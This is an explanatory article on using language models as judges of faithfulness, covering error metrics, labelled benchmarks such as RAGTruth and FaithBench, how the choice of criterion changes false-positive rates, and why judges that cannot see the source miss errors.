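# LLM judges of faithfulness: how the judge model, the prompt and access to the source affect accuracy

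## What a faithfulness judge does and how its errors are counted

Language models often write from supplied material, such as an article to summarise, passages found by a search or a table of records. Their output is faithful when that material supports every claim in it. Checking this by hand requires carefully comparing the two texts. For *RAGTruth*, a collection of machine-written answers and summaries, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) paid annotators $25 an hour and had two of them read each response. Developers who need to check thousands of outputs a day usually use another language model, called a judge, to report whether each output contains unsupported content. Judges miss some unfaithful text and flag some faithful text. How often they make each error depends on which model is used, what the prompt asks for and whether it includes the original material.

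Most of the research covers three kinds of output. Summaries condense a news article or a meeting transcript. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for passages relevant to a user's question, and a model answers from them. Data-to-text writing turns structured records, such as a restaurant's entries for parking, Wi-Fi and outdoor seating, into prose. The source is the article or transcript, the retrieved passages, or the records. Papers tend to call content that the source doesn't support a "hallucination", but the word also covers a different problem, statements that are untrue.

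### One judging call

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents a judging call as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes n candidate texts and returns a result R, which can be a score, a ranking or a selection. Faithfulness checks mostly use n = 1, meaning the judge labels one text without comparing it to another candidate.

The judge's prompt contains a criterion (the rule for what counts as an error), the item to judge, and the form the verdict must take. The fixed wording around the item is the prompt template. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the item consists of the response, the source and, if there was one, the instruction that produced the response. The criterion covers claims that conflict with the source and claims the source does not support. The judge answers H if the response contains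 either kind of claim and N if it does not, with a probability for each answer.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe one item from RAGTruth. A user wanted to know what people usually pay to put a second floor on their house. The system's search returned three passages, and its reply was that they did not establish the cost. Human annotators marked this reply as contradicting its source. When the researchers gave a judge only the reply, it reported no error in any of three runs. With the passages added to the prompt, the same judge flagged the reply and cited a passage that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A blind judge receives the output, and sometimes the question, but not the source. An informed judge also receives the source and is usually much more accurate.

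### From verdicts to a faithfulness rate

If a judge flags 120 summaries out of 1,000, the reported faithfulness rate is 88%. Public leaderboards use the same method. The company Vectara, for example, has compared more than 130 models by the share of their summaries that an automatic detector flags, as Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. The reported rate reflects both the summarizing model's errors and the judge's, so it needs correcting before anyone treats it as the true rate.

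A label for the whole response is also blunt. One slip among twenty claims earns the same verdict as twenty inventions. The usual alternative is to score claims. In *Ragas* (2023), a widely used recipe for evaluating RAG systems, a model first breaks the answer into short statements and then checks each statement against the retrieved text. The score is

F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that the judge finds supported. *FActScore* (2023) uses the same ratio for "atomic facts", statements that carry a single piece of information, and averages it over all the responses a model gives. The number of checks grows quickly. *MiniCheck* (2024) puts the FActScore biographies, which run to 110–150 words, at 26 to 41 facts each; with five documents to check per fact, that makes 130 to 205 comparisons for one short text.

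The ratio assumes, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) spells out, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally. The last assumption is the hardest to accept in practice, since a wrong drug dose then lowers the score no more than a wrong adjective. The score also ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less.

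A response is labeled unfaithful if any of its claims is unsupported, so a small error rate on claims can become a much larger one on responses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, and these errors are independent. For a fully faithful response with twenty claims, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

### Faithfulness, truth and reference answers

Take an invented source:

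> From May, the Hollin Hill observatory will photograph Jupiter on every clear night. Its new telescope has a 60-centimetre mirror and cost 140,000 euros. Volunteers will run it.

A model summarises it in four sentences.

| Output sentence | Relation to the source | Faithful? | Factually correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The observatory will photograph Jupiter on clear nights from May. | supported | yes | yes |
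| 2. Its telescope has a 90-centimetre mirror. | contradicted | no | no |
| 3. Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System. | absent | no | yes |
| 4. Jupiter takes about 30 years to orbit the Sun. | absent | no | no (it takes about 12) |

A claim is faithful if the source supports it, and factually correct if it is true of the world. The two criteria give different verdicts only on sentence 3. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states the difference formally. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that R, the text the judge checks against, does not entail. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if R entails the opposite of some claim, or if some specific claim (a date, a name, a number) is false. "Not entailed" is a much weaker condition than "contradicted",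 so a true claim that R neither entails nor contradicts makes the answer a hallucination only under the faithfulness criterion.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) calls an error like sentence 2 an intrinsic hallucination, because it misrepresents what the source contains, and calls additions like sentences 3 and 4 extrinsic hallucinations. In the summaries it studied, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, like sentence 4. That proportion may not hold for models that know more than the summarisers of 2020. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls an addition like sentence 3 a "factual hallucination" and notes that such additions could improve a summary. A true claim can also contradict its source, if the source is wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage which states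 that water has a smell, so that a summary calling water odourless is unfaithful.

The score for the four sentences also depends on the formula. The output scores 1/4 if the formula takes the share of supported claims, 2/4 if it takes the share of true claims, and 3/4 if it counts only contradictions as errors, as some tools do. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used one such tool, DeepEval. DeepEval's "faithfulness" scores were between 0.893 and 0.902 for systems that retrieved passages, but 0.978 for a system with no passages, because no claim can contradict an empty source.

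A source also differs from a reference answer, which is one acceptable output for the same input, usually written by a person. A reference summary of the observatory notice might read: "Volunteers will run a new 140,000-euro telescope at Hollin Hill." This is a good summary, but it doesn't support sentence 1, which the source fully supports. A judge that treats the reference as the source will therefore flag faithful sentences because they include details the reference leaves out. In question answering, the reference is often a word or two, so almost any correct answer in full sentences goes beyond it.

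### Scoring before LLM judges

The oldest automatic scores, such as ROUGE and BLEU, compare an output with a reference by counting the word sequences they share. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) point out in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that these counts miss synonyms and give connecting words the same weight as the words that carry the facts. A single changed digit barely affects the score. BERTScore replaced exact matches with similarity between numerical representations of words, but it can rate two sentences on the same subject as similar even when they state different facts.

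Other methods compare the summary with the source itself. FEQA and QAGS generate questions about a summary, answer them once from the summary and once from the source, and compare the answers. A badly worded question or a wrong answer makes the result unreliable, and the extra models add computation. Fact-tuple methods extract triples of subject, relation and object from both texts and match them, which works poorly when a claim is implicit. Textual entailment has been the most durable approach. It uses a model trained on pairs of texts to predict whether one follows from the other. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* found that entailment scores tracked human judgements of faithfulness better than ROUGE or BERTScore.

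A shortage of training data limited entailment models, because people had labelled few realistic errors. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to write documents and claims with subtle mismatches, then trained a 770-million-parameter model on them. The model came within a point of GPT-4's average accuracy at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. By then, general-purpose models could apply a written criterion without training on the task, and writing a prompt had become the quickest way to set up a check. Small trained detectors are still used alongside LLM judges.

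### Five collections with known labels

Researchers measure how often a judge errs by running it on texts that already have correct labels. Much of the evidence comes from five collections of such texts.

RAGTruth contains 17,790 responses from six 2023 models, including GPT-4 and several Llama 2 models, to question-answering, data-to-text and news-summarisation tasks. Annotators marked the exact words at fault. They counted content that was missing from the source as an error even if it might be true, and tagged such cases separately. The usual split, as given in *LUMINA* (2025), is 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing.

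In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) collected 2,250 news summaries from systems that predate today's chat models. Three annotators labelled each sentence and named the type of any error. They found at least one error in 43% of the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and in 92% of those from XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries.

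LLM-AggreFact, released with *MiniCheck*, combines eleven existing human-labelled datasets, up from ten at release. Each label records whether a document supports a single claim or sentence, rather than a whole response. The texts range from news and dialogue to science and health care.

Most labels in *HaluEval* come from how the items were made rather than from human annotators. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and the supporting text, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer, such as U.S. Highway 70 where the right answer was U.S. Highway 60. They made 30,000 such items for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. These deliberate errors may differ from those that models make unprompted. People labelled only a further 5,000 general ChatGPT responses.

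To make FaithBench difficult, Bao and colleagues took summaries by ten models and kept the articles on which popular detectors disagreed most often.

 

For FaithBench, eleven annotators sorted the suspect passages into "unwanted" (contradicted or invented), "benign" (absent from the source but acceptable to a reader) and "questionable". Summaries with none of these count as "consistent". The first release had 660 summaries and a later one has 750. Accuracy on FaithBench is a poor predictor of accuracy on ordinary summaries, because the benchmark lacks easy cases.

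### Counting a judge's errors

Tamber and colleagues ran a judge called FaithJudge on FaithBench. FaithJudge's prompt includes human-annotated summaries of the same article as examples. The counts below exclude the benign and questionable summaries.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say unfaithful | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| People say faithful | 27 | 176 | 203 |
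| Total | 349 | 250 | 599 |

Recall is the share of unfaithful items that the judge flags, which is 322/396, or 81.3%. The false-positive rate is the share of faithful items that it flags, which is 27/203, or 13.3%. Each is calculated within a single row of the table, so neither depends on the ratio of unfaithful to faithful items. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which is 322/349, or 92.3%. It is calculated within a column, which combines items from both rows, so it does depend on that ratio.

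Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of faithful items left unflagged. Here, the mean of 81.3% and 86.7% is 84.0%. A judge that flags everything, flags nothing, or flags items at random with even odds scores 50%.

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two labellers with what chance would produce. The judge and the annotators agree on 498 of the 599 summaries, or 83.1%. If the judge had assigned its 349 flags at random, the expected agreement would be (396/599 × 349/599) + (203/599 × 250/599), or 52.7%. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that was achieved: (0.831 − 0.527) / (1 − 0.527) = 0.64. For comparison, two human annotators who labelled short answers for factual correctness in the study by Valjakka and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.808.

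Two judges can have the same balanced accuracy but make different kinds of errors. On RAGTruth's test responses, 943 unfaithful and 1,732 faithful, Liu and colleagues found that two judges had the same balanced accuracy, about 82.7%. Perplexity Decider, a model that only picks from a fixed list of verdicts, missed 31.5% of the unfaithful responses and flagged 3.2% of the faithful ones. The general-purpose model gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and flagged 28.8%. Those rates imply a precision of about 92% for Perplexity Decider and 64% for gpt-6-sol. Of the two, gpt-6-sol better suits someone who wants to catch every error, while Perplexity Decider better suits someone who has to read every flag.

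Here, "positive" always means "flagged as unfaithful", but some papers use it for the faithful class. *MiniCheck* codes a supported claim as 1 and an unsupported one as 0, the usual coding for positive and negative, yet its introduction uses "false positive" for a correct statement that a checker flags. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention, but precision and recall change. With "faithful" as the positive class, FaithJudge's precision drops from 92.3% to 70.4% (176/250), even though its verdicts are the same.

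### Why precision falls as errors become rarer

Let p be the share of unfaithful items among N responses, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate. There are pN unfaithful responses, and the judge flags r of them, which makes prN correct flags. It also flags f of the (1 − p)N faithful responses. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Now hold the judge fixed at r = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and vary only the texts it receives, 1,000 at a time.

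| Share unfaithful | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.90 | 0.14 |

When only 1% of outputs are unfaithful, eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, even though the judge is as accurate as before on faithful and unfaithful outputs taken separately. Kappa also falls, so kappas are hard to compare between collections with different shares of unfaithful outputs.

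The range in the table is realistic. In RAGTruth's question-answering task, annotators found errors in 510 of the 989 responses by Llama-2-7B, about 52%, and in 48 of the 989 by GPT-4, about 5%. Nine out of ten of the same judge's flags would be correct on the weaker model's answers, but fewer than one in three on the stronger model's. FaithJudge's precision of 92.3% is also high in large part because two thirds of the items in its test set were unfaithful. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision on summaries with a 5% error rate would be about 24%, though its false-positive rate might well be lower on summaries that were not chosen for difficulty.

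Measured precision is also lower where errors are rarer. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to find unfaithful responses, its precision was 64.3% on data-to-text writing and 33.2% on question answering, with recall above 90% on both. Across the whole corpus, 68.6% of data-to-text responses contain an error, compared with 29.1% of question-answering responses. The tasks differ in other ways, so the rarity of errors may not explain the whole drop in precision. Even the higher precision is unimpressive, because flagging every response would give a precision equal to p, the share of responses that contain an error, and the judge did about that well on data-to-text.

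The formula also gives the highest false-positive rate that is acceptable for a given use. If at least half the flags must be right, (1 − p)f can be no larger than pr, so f can be at most pr / (1 − p). With a recall of 0.9, that limit is 4.7% when 5% of responses are unfaithful and 0.9% when 1% are.

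## Deciding what counts as an error

A judge can keep its false positives low only if its criterion settles the ambiguous cases. Many of these are true statements that the source doesn't contain, which are errors under faithfulness but not under factual correctness. If the judge applies one criterion and the people checking its work apply the other, every such statement will look like a mistake by the judge, and a better model won't help. The criterion therefore has to be settled before choosing the model or writing the rest of the prompt.

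### Two definitions

Valjakka and colleagues write the two rules as functions of an answer a and the text R against which the judge checks it. Each function returns 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that c is a false specific detail, such as a wrong date

Here R ⊨ c means that R gives enough evidence for c, R ⊭ c means that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c.

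In their study, R was a short reference answer. For example, one question asked which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference was "Melbourne". The second answer below is close to one a model gave, and the others are invented for comparison.

| Answer | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne. | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria. | 1 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland. | 1 | 1 |
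| Sydney. | 1 | 1 |

If everything in R is true, any answer that breaks the factual rule also breaks the faithfulness rule, because a true text cannot support a false claim. But an answer can break the faithfulness rule without breaking the factual rule, as the second row shows. So if we scored a perfect faithfulness judge against labels for factual correctness, its only errors would be false positives.

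The rules also require different evidence. Applying the faithfulness rule requires only reading a and R, while applying the factual rule also requires knowing or looking up whether Melbourne is the capital of Victoria.

### Seven judges under both rules

Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in about equal numbers from TriviaQA; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts; and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered all 300. One annotator labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference and consulting outside sources where the reference did not settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 271, which gives the kappa of 0.808 already mentioned.

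Seven judges then labelled the same answers under three prompts. The first prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and it included an instruction not to use outside knowledge. The second counted only contradictions and false specific details, included a reminder that a claim is not contradicted just because the reference omits it, and set out the decision as a series of questions. The third added questions for edge cases but did not consistently improve on the second.

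The table compares the first two prompts for three of the judges on Llama-3-8B's answers. The annotator labelled 134 of these 300 answers as hallucinations.

| Judge | Criterion in the prompt | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | faithfulness | 110 | 1 | 55% | 99% | 0.306 |
| GPT-5.4 | factual correctness | 20 | 13 | 86% | 90% | 0.779 |
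| Claude Opus 4.7 | faithfulness | 27 | 16 | 81% | 88% | 0.712 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | factual correctness | 17 | 18 | 87% | 87% | 0.764 |
| Llama-3-8B | faithfulness | 59 | 36 | 62% | 73% | 0.370 |
| Llama-3-8B | factual correctness | 13 | 85 | 79% | 37% | 0.303 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 133 of the 134 hallucinations but also flagged 110 correct answers, so 133 of its 243 flags were right. Under the factual prompt, 121 of its 141 flags were right. Switching prompts made an even larger difference on Mistral-7B's answers, which tended to be longer. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers, and its kappa was 0.021, barely above chance. The factual prompt raised kappa to 0.619.

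GPT-5.4's errors under the faithfulness prompt are close to those of the perfect faithfulness judge described above. This suggests that GPT-5.4 followed its instructions closely, and that the low kappa comes mostly from the mismatch between those instructions and the labels.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less. With the faithfulness prompt it flagged only 27 correct answers, so it probably passed many true additions that the prompt defined as errors. That leniency helps its score when the labels are for factual correctness, but the same verdicts would count as misses if the labels were for faithfulness. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two models differ.

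The Llama-3-8B judge, which was labelling its own answers in this table, became too lenient under the factual prompt. Its false positives fell from 59 to 13, but its misses rose from 36 to 85. On the Mistral-7B answers, it missed 117 of 153 hallucinations under the same prompt. It could apply the factual rule to easy items, since it had passed a check of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that a small model often fails to recognise that a detail is false, and the factual rule then gives it no reason to flag the detail.

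The factual prompt reduced false positives and increased misses in all 21 pairings of a judge with a set of answers. Kappa rose in 19 of the 21, and both exceptions involved the Llama-3-8B judge.

### Criterion or layout?

The second prompt was longer than the first and had a decision tree, so its layout might have caused the improvement. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote two more prompts. One put the faithfulness criterion into a decision tree, and the other stated the factual criterion in a few lines, including the sentence "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

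| Criterion | Short prompt | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | kappa 0.409, 266 false positives | kappa 0.305, 317 false positives |
| Factual correctness | kappa 0.714, 60 false positives | kappa 0.739, 56 false positives |

Changing from the faithfulness criterion to the factual one raised kappa by 0.305 with the short prompts and by 0.434 with the decision trees. Adding the decision tree made little difference under the factual criterion and lowered kappa by about 0.1 under the faithfulness criterion. The gain therefore came from changing the criterion, but only the faithfulness prompts banned outside knowledge, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the ban from that of the definition.

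The researchers also tested whether true additions were the reason answers were flagged under the faithfulness prompt. They took the 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one down to the words that answered the question, without changing or adding any. People checked the cuts and rejected two, which left 138 pairs. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, including the one about the River Yarra, and four went from passed to flagged.

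More than half of these false positives disappeared when the additions were removed. The others are harder to explain. Some of the shortened answers may still have contained additions, because the people who checked the cuts looked only at whether the answer itself was still there.

Older methods can have the same problem. Valjakka and colleagues also ran an entailment model on each reference and answer. At its standard threshold, it flagged 155 of Llama-3-8B's 166 correct answers.

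### When faithfulness is the target

All these false positives are errors only by the standard of factual correctness. Nobody labelled the 900 answers for faithfulness, and by a faithfulness standard many of GPT-5.4's 110 false positives would be correct flags. The study therefore does not show that a strict criterion is wrong for summaries or for answers drawn from retrieved passages, where, as Valjakka and colleagues note, faithfulness is often the intended target. If a developer used their factual prompt to check the observatory summary, the judge would pass "Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System", although the notice never mentions this.

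The judges also saw only short reference answers. A full article supports much more of what a summary contains, so the two rules should disagree less often on summaries. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, provide a rough measure of how often they still do. Two annotators labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 machine-written summaries. The definitions use D for the document, E for knowledge of the world and s for the sentence:

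| Class | Definition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | D ⊨ s | 74% |
| Contradicting or fabricated | D ⊨ ¬s, or neither D nor D and E together support s | about 15% |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D and E together support s | about 9% |

The few remaining sentences either state no fact or can be read in more than one way. D includes knowledge of the language, so an ordinary synonym does not count as outside knowledge. On these summaries, a perfect judge would report an error rate of about 24% if Out-Dependent sentences count as errors and about 15% if they do not. Both figures are probably higher than for ordinary summaries, because the documents came from FaithBench, which selected for difficulty.

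### Additions from world knowledge

One Out-Dependent summary sentence in that collection says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. The article reports that he put on a green jacket in 1963, younger than anyone before him, and received his sixth in 1986. A reader has to know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket to recognize the sentence as a paraphrase rather than an invention.

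The definition of Out-Dependent also covers the sentence about Jupiter, because D and E together support anything that E supports alone. Yet the golf sentence uses outside knowledge to restate something in the article, while the Jupiter sentence adds a new fact. A criterion can sensibly accept the first and reject the second, but only if it explicitly distinguishes restating the article from adding to it.

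FaithBench's "benign" label, for acceptable additions, is hard to apply consistently. One source gives the director and writers of *Finding Dory* without calling it a film, and the annotators labelled a summary's addition of that fact benign. Another source reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and more than two dozen other countries as of 22 February 2020. A summary called them cases of "the disease", and the annotators labelled that an unwanted hallucination, although both additions are easy to infer from the context. Ding and colleagues found further inconsistencies. For example, one source refers only to the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary dates the shortlist to 2014. All the FaithBench annotators labelled that summary sentence consistent, although working out the year takes outside knowledge.

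Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected score similar to kappa that allows for more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.748 on the clear classes, consistent and unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third class. These scores were calculated after the annotators had discussed their differences. Before the discussion, agreement could be as low as zero.

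The choice of rule also changes which summariser looks best. If only unwanted content counts as an error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has errors in 49% of its FaithBench summaries and ranks fourth of ten models. If questionable and benign content also count, that rises to 84% and it falls to a tie for seventh, while GPT-4o drops from first to second.

The definition of an error also changes the judge's measured precision, even when its verdicts stay the same. The precision of 92.3% given earlier for FaithJudge leaves out the benign and questionable summaries, which Tamber and colleagues excluded as too ambiguous. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and 38 of the 67 questionable ones. Including them brings its total to 421 flags, of which 394 are correct if both groups count as errors (a precision of 93.6%) and 322 if neither does (76.5%).

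Developers also cannot rely on a judge to be strict by default. Ding and colleagues gave several general-purpose models, including GPT-5, written definitions of every class, but the models still recognised few of the Out-Dependent sentences and labelled most of them as supported.

### Fair inference

People also disagree about what a text implies. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied such inferences in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* Five models wrote one sentence on what the speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the sentences using Amazon Bedrock's ready-made faithfulness metric, which assesses whether a response stays grounded in the context. Three human raters scored each of 60 sampled sentences for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

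In one excerpt, the interviewer exclaims, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot." A model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. Human raters gave this sentence an average of 4.89 on a five-point scale. The judge gave it a 2, with the explanation that it introduced information "not explicitly stated". A sentence that described a teacher as frustrated by an unreliable system also got a 2 from the judge, but 4.22 from the human raters.

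The judge could also be too generous. One excerpt reads "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model turned it into a description of extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave that description full marks for faithfulness, while people gave it 2.22. It would explain both kinds of error if the judge gave more weight to shared topic and wording than to meaning.

This evidence is limited because Han and colleagues chose these examples for their large disagreement, and the human scores measure the quality of an interpretation, which is broader than faithfulness. Individual raters also agreed only modestly with one another. Still, the examples show that "grounded in the context" doesn't specify whether an implied emotion counts as grounded. People checking summaries will usually want to allow implied emotions for interviews but may not for contracts.

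Such cases are common in benchmarks too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 collections in which people had labelled whether a document supports a statement. It found that 159 items (9.1%) were ambiguous and another 117 (6.7%) were mislabelled. These are minimum figures, because people checked only the 344 items for which language models had given a plausible argument against the existing label.

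Of the ambiguous items, 38% involved documents with incomplete or indirect information. For example, the statement might give a person's full name when the document gives only part of it. In 30%, the wording could be read in more than one way. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. In 10%, the ambiguity came from numerical precision, as when the document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000.

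Removing the ambiguous items and correcting the wrong labels changed the ranking of the judges. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version fell from second place to fifth, behind several larger models.

### Sentences that need no support

Some sentences make no factual claim. Ding and colleagues put "would you like to learn more?" in a separate category because it contains nothing to verify. A formula that counts every unsupported statement as an error will penalise such sentences.

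The pilot study in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) used three-part questions about subjects such as visas and university admission. The supplied material often covered only some of the parts, so answering well meant acknowledging what was missing. Ragas gave less than full marks to all twenty answers in the comparison, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. It counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported statements.

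Exempting every such statement would be a mistake, though, because a statement that the source lacks something is a claim the judge can check against the source. The system that reported no established cost for adding a second floor was wrong, because its passages gave a price range. Advice such as "check the fee with the university" needs no support unless it also contains a factual claim, as in "check the fee, which rises every September."

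In the same pilot, once the models were told to use only the supplied material, most of the remaining errors were overstatements. One answer gave 6.5 as the English test score needed, although the material had it only as the score most programmes require. Another answer was a flat "no" where the material had "many job sites prohibit bots". Both answers resemble paraphrases but make stronger claims than the material does. Mohammadi found such cases difficult for both the judge and the person labelling them.

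### Writing the rule down

Published prompts settle some of these points. The judge prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) accepts paraphrase, and it accepts direct inference if it is strictly logical and uses only the supplied text. The prompt in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026), written for dialogue, accepts both the supplied passage and the earlier conversation as evidence, and exempts conversational filler. It also counts broken or repetitive text as a hallucination. This rule is best avoided because it mixes bad writing with unsupported claims in the hallucination rate.

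For summaries of news articles, a fuller criterion might read:

> Flag the summary if it makes a factual claim that the article contradicts or does not support. The article supports a claim if the claim restates it or follows from it by logic or simple arithmetic. Accept rounding that would not mislead a reader. You may use general knowledge to recognise what a name or phrase in the article refers to, but not to accept new facts. A new fact is an error even if it is true. A claim stronger than the article's is also an error, for example "will" where the article has "may". Ignore questions, advice and offers of help unless they state a fact. If the summary reports that the article lacks some information, check that the information is missing.

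Under this rule, the golf sentence passes and the Jupiter sentence fails. Calling *Finding Dory* a film is fine, and so is rounding 1000.3 to 1000 in most contexts. For a service whose summaries should include helpful background, the rule could instead accept well-known facts, but the judge would then have to identify which facts are true. For interviews, the rule could allow mention of a feeling that the speaker's words clearly convey.

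The people who label the test items need the same rule as the judge, and any change to it means labelling again. In Mohammadi's pilot, the judge and the author agreed on 28 of 30 parts (kappa 0.89) under a rule that did not cover correct answers with an added claim. After Mohammadi added a separate verdict for these, they agreed on 18 of 30 parts in a new sample (kappa 0.45). With written rules on advice, paraphrase and overstatement, they agreed on 20 of 30 parts in a third sample (kappa 0.52), or 22 of 30 with a stronger judge. These results cannot show how much the written rules helped, because the samples were small, came from different sets of answers and had a single labeller, who made five of the twelve errors and borderline calls in the second round. But agreement was clearly lower on the stricter task than in the pilot.

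Even with a careful rule, reasonable people will disagree on some items. A third label for these items helps human annotators more than it helps the judge. When Tamber and colleagues had FaithJudge label summaries as consistent, benign or unwanted, it correctly labelled only 10 of the 84 benign ones. It is simpler to have the judge answer yes or no, have the annotators mark the doubtful items, and calculate precision twice, once counting those items as errors and once not.

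## What is lost when the judge cannot see the source

Even a carefully written criterion is of little use if the judge has nothing to check the claims against. In the RAGTruth case described earlier, the judge caught the false reply about the cost of a second floor only when it could see the price range in the passages. Without them, the reply's claim that the information was missing looks fine, because a careful system should admit when it lacks information.

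Kumar and colleagues explain the failure by comparing two sets of passages from which the system could have written the same reply. The reply is faithful if the passages give no price and unfaithful if they give a price range. A judge that cannot see the passages receives the same input in both cases, so apart from random variation between runs it returns the same verdict, which must be wrong in one of them. In symbols, let v(y, w) be the correct verdict on output y when the source is w. If v(y, w₁) ≠ v(y, w₂), no function of y alone can be right for both.

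This rule is a case of the data-processing inequality from information theory, which holds that processing an input cannot add information it lacks. Longer reasoning and repeated runs process the same input again, so they cannot recover the missing price.

The same argument limits precision. Suppose 30% of replies that decline to give a figure are unfaithful but read just like the faithful ones. A judge without the source can pass all these replies and miss every error, or flag them all and be wrong in 70% of its flags. Flagging some at random still gives a precision of about 30%. The judge can do better only when an error is detectable without the source, for instance because the output contradicts itself or conflicts with information the judge already has.

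### What world knowledge can replace

A judge model can also draw on what it learned in training. The four-sentence summary of the observatory notice shows where this helps. The notice is invented, so no model can have learned its contents.

| Output sentence | Faithful? | What a blind judge could know |
|---|---|---|
| The observatory will photograph Jupiter on clear nights from May. | yes | nothing about this observatory |
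| Its telescope has a 90-centimetre mirror. | no | only that such mirrors exist |
| Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System. | no | that the sentence is true |
| Jupiter takes about 30 years to orbit the Sun. | no | that the sentence is false |

A judge relying on world knowledge reaches the right verdict only on the sentence about the orbit. It wrongly accepts the sentence about the largest planet, which is true but doesn't appear in the notice, and it has to guess on the other two. World knowledge can substitute for the source when the source repeats well-known facts and the output gets one of them wrong. It is of little help with a company's internal documents, last week's meeting or a restaurant's opening hours, and it can mislead the judge when the source is mistaken or describes a change that happened after the model was trained.

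A judge's world knowledge can also distort its verdicts even when it can see the source. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked models to locate unsupported content in more than 1,000 examples. One of the two main difficulties they identified was that models struggled with information that was true but missing from the source, because it matched what they already knew. The 2023 HaluEval results are consistent with this. ChatGPT could see the article when it judged summaries, yet it missed 3,868 of the unfaithful ones, including 3,106 from a category that Li and colleagues describe as factually correct but in conflict with the context.

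*Task Matters* (2025) reports a related problem in judges that compare a response with a supplied correct answer. Where GPT-4o disagreed with human annotators, it tended to favor its own knowledge. This finding comes from a qualitative reading of the disagreements, so the paper gives no rate.

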